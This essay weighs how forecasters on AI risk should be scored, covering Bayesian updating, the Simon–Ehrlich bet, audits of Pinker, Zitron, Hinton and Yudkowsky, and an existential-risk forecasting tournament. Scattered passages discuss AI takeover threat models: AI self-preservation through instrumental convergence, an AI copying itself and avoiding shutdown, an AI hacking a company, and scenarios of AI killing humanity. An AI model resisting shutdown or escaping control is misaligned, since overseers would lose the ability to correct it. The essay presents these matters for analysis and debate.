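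Alexander also works out how fast such warnings should lose credibility. Suppose one theory gives each new shipment of weapons to Ukraine a 2% chance of provoking Russia to use a nuclear weapon, while a rival theory gives it no chance. A reader who starts at even odds and sees three shipments pass safely should move from 50% to

```
0.98³ / (0.98³ + 1)  ≈  48.5%
```

which is hardly a defeat for the worried theory. The same arithmetic answers a jibe of Mueller's, that alarmists who put the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% will be able to boast in 2036 that they were 90% right. A reader who starts at even odds between them and someone who says 0% should end up at about 47%. Mueller is right that survival alone will barely embarrass them, but that follows from the number they gave and isn't a trick.

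Confident warnings should lose more credibility when they prove wrong. Alexander imagines a commentator who says at every election that there is a 90% chance the winners will end democracy. A reader who started out thinking she was as likely to be right as wrong should barely trust her after three ordinary elections. OpenAI gave no percentage in 2019, but someone who admits to being unsure about a decision has made only a weak prediction and should lose little credibility if the danger does not appear.

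Alexander's argument assumes that AI will become dangerous at some point. He thinks it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists, and the Hugging Face break-in supports him on hacking. But a skeptic may think that no level of AI would cause extinction, in which case the analogy of a doctor warning about a drug's toxic dose would not apply to that risk.

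A small calculation can include both possibilities. Give 50% to the claim that no level of AI is dangerous, and spread the other 50% evenly over ten levels of capability, so that each has a 5% chance of being the first dangerous one. Now suppose the first five levels turn out to be safe. That rules out 25 percentage points, and Bayes' rule rescales the remaining 75 so that they add up to 100%:

```
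chance that any level is dangerous:    25 / 75  ≈  33%    (was 50%)
chance that the next one is:            5 / 75  ≈  6.7%   (was 5%)
```

After five safe levels, the skeptic is right that the alarmists are less likely to be correct overall, but the alarmist is also right that the next level is more likely to be dangerous than the first one was. This is because the probability once assigned to danger at the first five levels is now spread over the remaining possibilities, including danger at the levels that are left.

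Many people instead reason in a way that resembles Laplace's rule of succession. This rule assumes that every release has the same unknown chance of disaster, and that every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely at the start. After n safe releases, the chance that the next one ends in disaster is 1/(n + 2). In the model with ten levels, it is 1/(20 − n), as long as some levels remain.

| Safe so far | Any level dangerous (ten levels) | Next level dangerous (ten levels) | Next release dangerous (Laplace) |
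|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 6.7% | 14.3% |
| 9 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0% | no level left | 8.3% |

Under Laplace's rule, each safe release makes the next one look safer, while in the ten-level model each makes the next look more dangerous until the levels run out. Laplace's rule suits repeated trials of the same thing, such as another million people using a model already public. It suits a new model less well, because a new model is built to do things the last one couldn't.

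The ten levels are not a realistic forecast either, since nobody knows how many there are or how likely each is to be where danger begins. Someone who had expected trouble early might give 8% to each of the first five levels and 2% to each of the last five. After five safe levels, that person should put the chance that the next one is dangerous at 2/60, or 3.3%, well below the 8% for the first. So a false alarm should change the views of someone who was confident in it much more than those of someone who expected the danger later. A few quiet months after a release are also weaker evidence of safety than the calculation assumes, because people may not yet have found the worst uses.

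### The bet between Simon and Ehrlich

One bet shows how little even a clear result can settle. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more than $1,000 after ten years, adjusted for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him.

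All five metals became cheaper in real terms, although the world's population grew by more than 800 million. In October 1990 Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07. People have cited the result ever since as proof that prophets of scarcity, and by extension prophets of doom, are wrong.

The winner of the bet depends on the decade and on how prices are measured. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski (2010) reran it for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of them. Many of those periods overlap, so they contain only about ten separate decades' worth of evidence, but Simon was clearly lucky in his starting date. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy (2020) measured prices by how long people had to work to buy the metals, and found that Simon would have won most of the time.

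Simon may still have the better argument, and he deserves some credit for winning a bet on terms Ehrlich chose. But a forecaster who always expects things to turn out fine would have won the same bet without knowing anything about metals. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon declined because he wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy, rather than the state of the environment. Ehrlich's best-known prediction, that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, had already failed by the time he chose his five metals.

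## Scoring the skeptics: Steven Pinker and Ed Zitron

Simon was a skeptic about scarcity, and skeptics about AI have also made forecasts that can be checked. In 2026 two writers reviewed some of them. Scott Alexander confronted the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker with statements Pinker had made about AI since 2019. Dan Luu, a programmer, checked the predictions of Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and podcaster who thinks the AI industry is a bubble. Both skeptics predicted poorly what AI would be able to do. Pinker's record is harder to interpret because he mainly argues that AI will not destroy humanity, and his forecasts about capability are only an indirect test of that.

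### Three statements since 2019

Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on September 20, 2026, and Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called such debates a spectator sport and explained why he doubts the predictions of doom. One of his reasons was that alarmists treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals to dull humans to smart humans and on to omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others.

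Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered that at every stage Pinker had thought it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. He dates the first such statement to 2019, around the time of GPT-2. The second comes from a 2022 exchange that also involved Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Marcus had noticed that GPT-3 could fail to say how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander expected bigger models to stop making such mistakes, but Pinker guessed they would not. In a 2023 interview, Pinker noted that chatbots could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

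GPT-4 came out the next month and could count the trophies. As Alexander points out, an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Whether AI has improved "exponentially" depends on the measure. A test score that stops at 100% can't keep growing exponentially, but the length of task that AI can complete, as METR measures it, has kept doubling, which is exponential growth in the ordinary sense.

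Pinker looks somewhat better in context. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, Aaronson recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, which were real, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Pinker also had a theory behind his guess, which he explained by comparing superintelligence to Superman's powers. Steroids make people faster and stronger, but nobody should expect larger doses to produce flight and X-ray vision. He thought "superintelligence" was a similar bundle of imagined powers, with no single underlying thing to scale up.

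That theory implies that progress in one ability should reveal little about the others. Alexander replies that abilities tend to rise together. Studies have found a general factor of cognition across animal species, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without special training in either. This counts against Pinker more than the trophies do, because it concerns his reasons as well as his result. He could say that he doubted only that larger models would be enough, and that much recent progress came from other training methods. That would be a fair defense for the latest results, but not for GPT-4, which owed a great deal to scale.

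A reader can't calculate a hit rate from three statements in seven years, though, especially when an opponent selected them. Alexander says in the same letter that he considers Pinker's public writing on AI dishonorable. But all three errors are in the same direction, which suggests that Pinker tends to mistake the current limits of AI for lasting ones.

### Pinker's answer

Pinker's long November reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), opens with Alexander's own record. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He has also put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity between one in five and one in three. Pinker observes that 2027, which Alexander and his co-authors had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away.

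It's reasonable to hold Alexander to his forecasts, but this one was not yet due in late 2026, so a fair scorer would have to leave it open. "AI 2027" gave 2027 as the most likely year for AI to reach roughly human level, and in its scenario AI kills humanity three years after that. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, considers it the most likely year but still expects AI to reach that level in a different one. Pinker does mention that the authors' median dates were later.

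Pinker's complaint about the probabilities is harder to answer. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in the novelist's voice, quotes him calling them "moods with decimal points". Nobody will ever be able to properly score a 25% chance of extinction, since survival would count only slightly against it and extinction would leave no one to do the scoring. But the same objection applies to a probability of nearly zero. Pinker made a better suggestion in his first letter, that bets should be about verifiable predictions.

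Robbins has Pinker winning by two and a half points to one, but notes that the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it.

### Which of Pinker's arguments survive

Suppose that Pinker was simply wrong about capability. To see how much this matters for danger, it helps to split the risk into two factors. Imagine a reader who had taken both from Pinker and put each at 10% (the numbers are invented):

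```
risk  =  P(AI becomes very powerful) × P(people lose control, if it does)

before:   0.10 × 0.10  =   1%
after:    1.00 × 0.10  =  10%
```

The reader's estimate of the total risk should rise tenfold. But the two men disagree mainly about the second factor, which the failed forecasts did not test. The reader might also trust Pinker's judgment less in general, which could raise or lower their estimate of that factor.

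Some of Pinker's arguments don't depend on how capable AI is. Since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he has argued that alarmists confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which evolution gave to some animals but nobody has to build into a machine. Even a much smarter machine might lack that drive. The failed forecasts don't weaken this argument, but readers who commented on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* raised a different problem. They complained that Pinker had for years shown no familiarity with instrumental convergence, the alarmists' point that almost any goal favors self-preservation. Self-preservation doesn't require a drive to dominate, just as a chess program doesn't need one to take its opponent's queen.

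Pinker has also argued that a machine clever enough to conquer the world would be clever enough to know that people who asked for paperclips did not want to be made into paperclips. Current models understand instructions far better than the models of 2018 did, which strengthens his premise. But the premise leaves open whether a system will act on what it understands, since a con artist can understand what victims want and still cheat them.

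The claim that knowledge requires observation and experiment is also sound. An AI can prove a theorem by computation alone, but it can't find out how a new drug affects people unless somebody takes it. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania and Pinker discussed the related idea that intelligence has diminishing returns. Both ideas are reasons to expect some AI capabilities to arrive slowly, but they apply less well to hacking, where an attacker can run thousands of experiments on software in an afternoon.

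Pinker's forecasting record does more to weaken his claim that dependence on people will keep AI in check. According to Robbins, Pinker regards AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as insurance, while Alexander expects people to hand over control voluntarily. How long that insurance lasts depends on when machines can run factories and power stations, so his claim rests on a forecast about capability. So does his argument that engineers improve technology gradually and test it as they go, since it is more reassuring if progress is slow.

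Pinker also accuses the alarmists of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", in a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces. He is right that a chain of reasoning is less probable than any of its links. If an argument has five steps and each has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before, the conclusion has a 33% chance of holding (0.8⁵). At 50% per step, the chance is 3%. So a reader can accept Pinker's point about long chains and still end up at the top of Alexander's range. The dispute is about how dubious each assumption is, and a 2022 forecast about trophies doesn't help much to settle it.

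### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron's forecasts are easier to score because many of them concern companies that publish accounts. Zitron runs a public relations firm, hosts a podcast and writes a newsletter with nearly 115,000 subscribers. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu calls him the most widely cited AI skeptic he has seen. Luu discloses that he owns AI companies, mainly through index funds, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. He has not scrutinized only skeptics, since in 2022 he reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists and found them generally wrong.

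He starts with one talk, which he says he picked arbitrarily, to show how Zitron reasons. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and argued that the big technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were forcing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu set their results against this (in billions of dollars, by calendar year):

| Company | Revenue, 2024 → 2025 | Profit, 2024 → 2025 | Revenue growth, first half of 2026 |
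|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 165 → 201 | 69 → 83 | 30% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 350 → 403 | 112 → 129 | 23% |
| Microsoft | 262 → 305 | 118 → 143 | 18% |

Luu considers the defense that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet, then turns to Zitron's evidence, which he finds no better than the prediction. Zitron relied on an outside tracking firm's figures for a fall in Facebook's users, but Meta's own figures show no sustained decline. Zitron also blamed Google's troubles on one executive, who he said had ruined its search engine. Luu, who was at Google in 2013, agrees that search has serious problems. But Google also owns YouTube and a cloud business, so it could keep growing even if search did not. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* quotes a similar complaint from Luu, that Zitron blames the investor Marc Andreessen for these companies' pursuit of growth, when they would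 have pursued it anyway.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces several of the later entries. Zitron expected Cursor, which makes AI software for programmers, to sell at a fire-sale price, and thought even $10 billion implausible. It sold in 2026 for $60 billion. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he answered, "No later than Q2 2026". That forecast had a clear deadline, and Zitron confirmed that it had failed when he wrote in *Premium* on November 20 that the bubble "is yet to burst" (Zitron, 2026).

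Luu also lists false statements about the past, such as Zitron's claim in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. These are more worrying than a missed forecast, because bad luck can't explain them.

Luu acknowledges that someone could have Zitron's record despite having reasonable grounds for each prediction, or be right every time for the wrong reasons. A forecaster who makes ten independent predictions, each with a 70% chance of coming true, will get at least half of them wrong about 15% of the time. Zitron's predictions are also far from independent. If demand for AI had collapsed in 2025, he would probably have been right about both Cursor and the bubble, so his misses on them count as little more than one. Luu's case against Zitron is strong mainly because Luu examined his reasoning separately and found that it failed too.

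### What Zitron can still say

In the same November newsletter, Zitron objects to people who tell critics of a bubble that "being early is the same thing as being wrong". He is partly right. An investor who bets against a bubble two years too soon may go bankrupt, but a reader who only wants to know whether the money will ever come back can tolerate a two-year error, as long as the predicted date isn't pushed back every time it arrives. *AI Bubble 2027*, from Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, is more useful in this respect because it lists events that he thinks have to happen before the era is over, starting with slower growth at Nvidia, and cites an investor's estimate that funding would run out around February 2027.

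Zitron says that AI's hacking skills don't disprove his larger thesis that people have overstated both what AI can do and what it will earn. The claim about earnings is still unsettled. Tsai quotes a reader who defends it on three grounds: heavy users may switch to cheaper open models, managers are pushing AI on staff without understanding it, and too many data centers could damage the banks and insurers that paid for them. None of these arguments depends on Zitron having been right about Cursor. But The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* points out that costs have fallen and that businesses do use AI. Anyone arguing in 2026 that AI is a bubble would therefore have to show either that current use is a fad or that it can't pay for all the construction. According to the article, Zitron hints at both points but seldom argues for them.

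The half about capability has fared much worse, and Zitron has retreated a little. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) conceded in August that language models can do "more" than they used to. Asked to imagine what they could do in a year, he wrote, "the same thing, I guess?" Readers can check that answer in August 2027.

### How to audit a forecaster fairly

Luu's audit is better than Alexander's, though neither is complete. Luu reports on the predictions he saw, and Zitron publishes so much that someone else might find different ones. Deciding which predictions count before looking at how they turned out would fix this. HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) comes close to doing so for Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. By late November 2026, it had collected 14,035 forecasts from 670 threads and graded 5,807 of them, of which 41% had cleanly come true.

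Its entries also show why a complete list isn't enough. One successful forecast was that Bitcoin would "crash" in 2026. Bitcoin fell below $60,000 in November, but whether people call that a crash would probably depend on what they had predicted. Somebody has to define the terms in advance and settle who will judge the result. Pinker ran into this problem with a 2017 bet against the astronomer Martin Rees, who had predicted that bioterror or a laboratory accident would cause a million casualties in a single event starting by the end of 2020. After covid-19, the outcome of the bet depended on where the virus had come from, which experts were still disputing years later.

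Another entry is a prediction that Jensen Huang would "eventually" return as head of Nvidia, which he did one week later. But the prediction had no deadline, so it could not have been proved wrong while he was alive. A deadline also protects the forecaster, because critics can't declare a prediction wrong before it is due.

The difficulty of the predictions is the hardest thing to allow for. A user predicted on November 12 that Anthropic would go public that month, and on November 19 it did. The company had already filed the papers, so the correct prediction is weak evidence of foresight. A correct prediction that most informed people doubted would be much stronger evidence. The obvious check is to compare the forecaster with a simple rule, such as assuming that every trend continues, and give credit only for doing better than the rule. By that standard, 41% could be excellent or terrible,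 depending on how surprising the predictions were.

Finally, a track record should come from questions that required the same skill as the new one. Predicting Meta's revenue takes knowledge of advertising, and predicting what the next model can do takes knowledge of how training methods scale. Predicting whether people will keep control of a superhuman system takes knowledge of the goals that training produces, of security, and of how companies and governments behave under pressure. A person could be excellent at any one of these and poor at the others. Zitron's misses are a good reason to ignore his next forecast about an AI company's sale price, but they are almost no evidence about extinction, which he was not forecasting.

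### Forecasters who always give the same answer

A forecaster can also have an excellent record and be useless. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), Alexander imagines a security guard who hears noises at night and always concludes that it's the wind. He is nearly always right because burglars rarely come, but his employer could replace him with a rock that has "it's the wind" written on it.

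A second guard, unlike him, goes to look. Suppose a burglar comes on one night in 1,000. The second guard raises the alarm on 90% of the nights with a burglar and 5% of the nights without one.

| Guard | How often he is right | Likelihood ratio for a burglar when he reports nothing | Likelihood ratio when he raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 99.9% | 1 / 1 = 1 | never raises it |
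| Looks | 95% | 0.10 / 0.95 ≈ 0.11 | 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 |

The second guard is wrong fifty times as often, but he is the only one worth paying. His alarm raises the chance of a burglar from 0.1% to about 1.8%, which is enough to justify a phone call, and his silence makes a burglar much less likely. The first guard says the same thing whether or not there is a burglar, so his 99.9% accuracy measures how safe the neighborhood is.

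Someone who answers every claim about new technology with "it won't happen" is like the first guard. Most dramatic predictions fail, so his record will look impressive, and a reader who doesn't know he always gives the same answer may mistake that record for insight. The damage grows when many experts use the same rule, because they will all agree and have good records, but they will all miss the one exception.

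Someone who always warns of disaster also has a likelihood ratio of 1. If a guard shouts "burglar" every night, he will be right on the night of the robbery, but his shout that night is no evidence of a burglar. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) goes through the familiar list of predicted apocalypses, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should judge separately. If one person had issued all those warnings, his warning about AI would not be evidence of danger. But most of them came from different people, so the list doesn't show that any particular alarmist has a ratio of 1.

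Real forecasters are rarely this constant. Pinker grants in his first letter that AI has real dangers, and Alexander's odds imply that humanity will more likely survive than not. Zitron comes closer to being constant, at least on AI companies, and the host of Newcomer's *Ed Zitron Unfiltered on OpenAI, Anthropic* pressed him on whether pure skepticism is its own kind of shtick. A reader can look for a time when the evidence went against a forecaster's usual view and the forecaster said so. If there has never been one, the forecaster's next verdict carries no information. Their arguments might still be good, but the reader has to check them.

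### The same rules for Hinton and Yudkowsky

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns that AI could take over, advised people to stop training radiologists. He said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025), Deena Mousa reports that American radiology programs offered a record number of training places in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015.

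Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This defense is much like Zitron's and deserves the same half credit. Software did become very good at reading certain scans, but following his advice would have worsened a shortage of doctors.

Hinton knew as much as anyone about how fast neural networks would learn to recognize images, but much less about how hospitals work, who is liable for a missed tumor, and what radiologists do when they aren't looking at scans. His wrong forecast about radiologists is a good reason to discount his forecasts of when AI will replace a profession. It should count only a little against his warnings about losing control of AI, about as much as Pinker's trophies count in the other direction.

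Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, has a longer record. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel collected its weak points. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by about 2010 and probably wipe out humanity. A couple of years later he thought his own small institute might build a superhuman AI around 2010. In 2008, debating the economist Robin Hanson, he was confident that a single project could leap far ahead of the rest of the world without enormous computing power. Garfinkel saw a pattern of dramatic and seemingly overconfident beliefs about technology. He also thought people were adopting Yudkowsky's conclusions as well as weighing his arguments, which is when a record matters most.

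Defenders reply that he was very young when he made the first two forecasts, and that he later told readers to treat anything he had written up to 2001 as the work of a different person. That seems fair, as long as his admirers don't count any early successes either. Defenders also object that the list is one-sided. Garfinkel acknowledges this, and says he stressed the negative because new members of the community tended to know only the positive. Like Alexander's three statements, Garfinkel's list shows a tendency, in this case to overconfidence, but doesn't give an error rate.

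Yudkowsky has had successes since. Around the time of Garfinkel's essay, he and Paul Christiano recorded their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, which is evidence favoring Yudkowsky's model of AI progress over Christiano's by about 2:1. Aaronson goes further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that he failed to see as far ahead as Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, so "the least I can do is update", and telling his readers to do the same.

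Aaronson should update his views on how powerful AI will become, and on how seriously to take people who predicted this early. But if Pinker's failures on capability are weak evidence that AI will escape control, so are Yudkowsky's successes. Yudkowsky's 2008 forecast of a sudden leap by one project is more relevant than either, because such a leap would leave no time to notice and correct mistakes, and this was an important part of why he expected disaster. Instead, several companies have advanced roughly together, using immense computing power and releasing a new model every few months. That doesn't rule out a later leap, but a reader who accepted his argument in 2008 should now find that part of it less convincing.

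## A forecasting tournament that tested both sides

Pinker, Zitron, Hinton and Yudkowsky each chose what to predict and how to phrase it, which makes their records hard to compare. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, researchers gave people on both sides of the argument about extinction the same questions, with the same definitions and deadlines, and offered them money for persuading each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* set out the results in July 2023.

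### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the organizers, uses this term for people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. According to Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, the founding studies limited the term to the top 2% of forecasters. The other 80 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate, from universities, think tanks and companies. About 30 of them specialized in AI.

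*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the economist who ran the tournament with Tetlock and others. Karger said the team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

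Participants first wrote down their forecasts alone. Superforecasters then joined teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts after comparing reasons. In the third stage the organizers merged superforecaster and expert teams, and in the fourth each team saw what the others had concluded. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, producing more than five million words.

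Teammates voted on whose explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. The institute also set money aside to reward accuracy on questions due in 2024 and 2030. It could not do this for 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, paying participants for accurately predicting what the experts and the superforecasters would say on the long-range questions. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people who had to predict superforecasters' answers forecast about as accurately as people paid for being right, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. However, no money depended on the headline figures below, which are participants' own beliefs.

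| Median forecast | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from nuclear war by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes by 2100 | 0.004% | 0.004% |

(The row about AGI comes from a survey after the tournament, which fewer people answered and which defined extinction less carefully.)

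The experts and the superforecasters agreed almost exactly about asteroids and other natural causes, for which there is a long record, so the experts weren't simply careless with small probabilities. The two groups disagreed mainly about what powerful AI would do to the world, and less about whether it would come. The experts expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the superforecasters expected it in 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%.

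### Four months of argument

In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts gave a 6% chance of extinction from AI and the superforecasters gave 0.5%. Their final forecasts were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved because the experts lowered their forecast, but that forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times at the start. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially influenced the other.

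Even the small convergence is doubtful. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger agreed that this was a big problem for measuring how much people changed their minds, though he thinks those who left would not have changed their views much anyway.

Some of the arguing was poor. Karger remembers an expert who based a forecast on the philosopher Toby Ord's book estimating the risks to humanity. A superforecaster, who wanted an argument rather than testimony, replied that this was one random philosopher's opinion. Several participants later complained about the format. One had waited more than a week for replies from a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and by then had forgotten what the question was about.

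The institute therefore tried again with fewer people and more time. It brought together 22 people from two sides, one that put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. They each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end they understood each other's arguments well but had barely converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The best one they found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point on average.

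One candidate event was an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The skeptics gave this a 1% chance of happening by 2030, and said it would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 1%. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 doesn't meet that condition, since breaking into a company is only part of it, but a skeptic who in good faith gave the finding a 1% chance should probably have raised that estimate since.

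The two sides were much closer about the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, and the skeptics gave 30%. These outcomes include not only extinction but also the loss of half the population along with a large drop in wellbeing, so the figures aren't directly comparable to those for 2100. Still, the 30% estimate suggests that the skeptics took the risk seriously, and much of their skepticism seems to have been about timing.

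Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried other people were. This fits the explanation, but someone who puts the long-range risk at 0.1% is also unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

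### What had come due by 2025

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. It gives both groups' probabilities for four of the resolved questions about AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

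| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. An earlier sign of this was a 2023 leak, mentioned in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million. The experts had said about $65 million, which Karger also expected to prove too low.

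AI has since moved beyond these tests. The leading models score close to the maximum on MATH and MMLU, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months after the Olympiad result. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. I doubt that many people in either group would give those numbers today.

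Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65:1 in favor of the experts' view of AI progress. But this counts one surprise four times, because the same improvement in language models produced all four results. If the first result already provided most of the evidence, the combined ratio is closer to 3:1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts on AI and climate may both tend to expect fast technological progress, which happened to be right for AI.

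Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. That difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups beat educated members of the public by a wide margin. But the individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

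### Why the scores can't separate the groups

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, averaged over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the Olympiad question, the two groups' probabilities would score

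```
experts:           (0.086 − 1)²  ≈  0.84
superforecasters:  (0.023 − 1)²  ≈  0.95
```

Both are very poor, but one question proves little, because even an excellent forecaster sometimes gives a low probability to something that then happens. A score also depends on how hard the questions were. Metaculus, a forecasting site, objected when critics likened a Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions to a coin flip. Someone who says 70% every time and is right exactly 70% of the time would score 0.21 despite being perfectly calibrated.

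Suppose one group really is better by 0.03 on the average question, and the difference on individual questions varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.2 (both numbers are invented). With 38 independent questions, the standard error of the average difference would be 0.2/√38, or about 0.03, so the noise would be as large as the real difference. Detecting it reliably would take about 180 independent questions. If the results on different questions have a correlation of 0.2, the formula for the effective number of sources gives

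```
38 / (1 + 37 × 0.2)  ≈  4.5
```

and the standard error rises to about 0.09. Thousands more questions with the same correlation would not help much, since their effective number can never exceed five.

These scores are also hard to use for judging views about extinction. A test can only separate people who give different answers, and Karger's team found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried made similar short-range forecasts. When the follow-up compared accuracy with estimates of long-range risk, the correlations were all close to zero. A score from 38 questions is noisy enough to hide a modest link, but the tournament is not evidence that forecasting skill leads people to think AI is safe.

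Waiting until 2100 would hardly settle the disagreement either. If humanity survives, the likelihood ratio favoring the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% will be 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03.

### Trusting the lower number

The argument for the superforecasters is still serious. They have shown on many questions that they can put sensible probabilities on uncertain events, and most experts have never been tested this way. They also spent months hearing the experts' case and had an incentive to engage with it, unlike a skeptic who has never met an alarmist. If they still thought the risk was below half a percent, the case may be weaker than the alarmists believe.

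Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's forecasts, seems to support the lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, reports that participants who scored better gave lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts on this measure gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, below even the superforecasters' figure. But that fifth was only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

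The bigger difficulty is the time range. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that mostly came due within two years, but the tournament asked about a date 78 years away. Their skill may carry over to such distant questions, but Big Think reports that it will take 10 to 20 years before anyone can begin to check. Tetlock himself doubted that forecasts far beyond the usual range would be useful.

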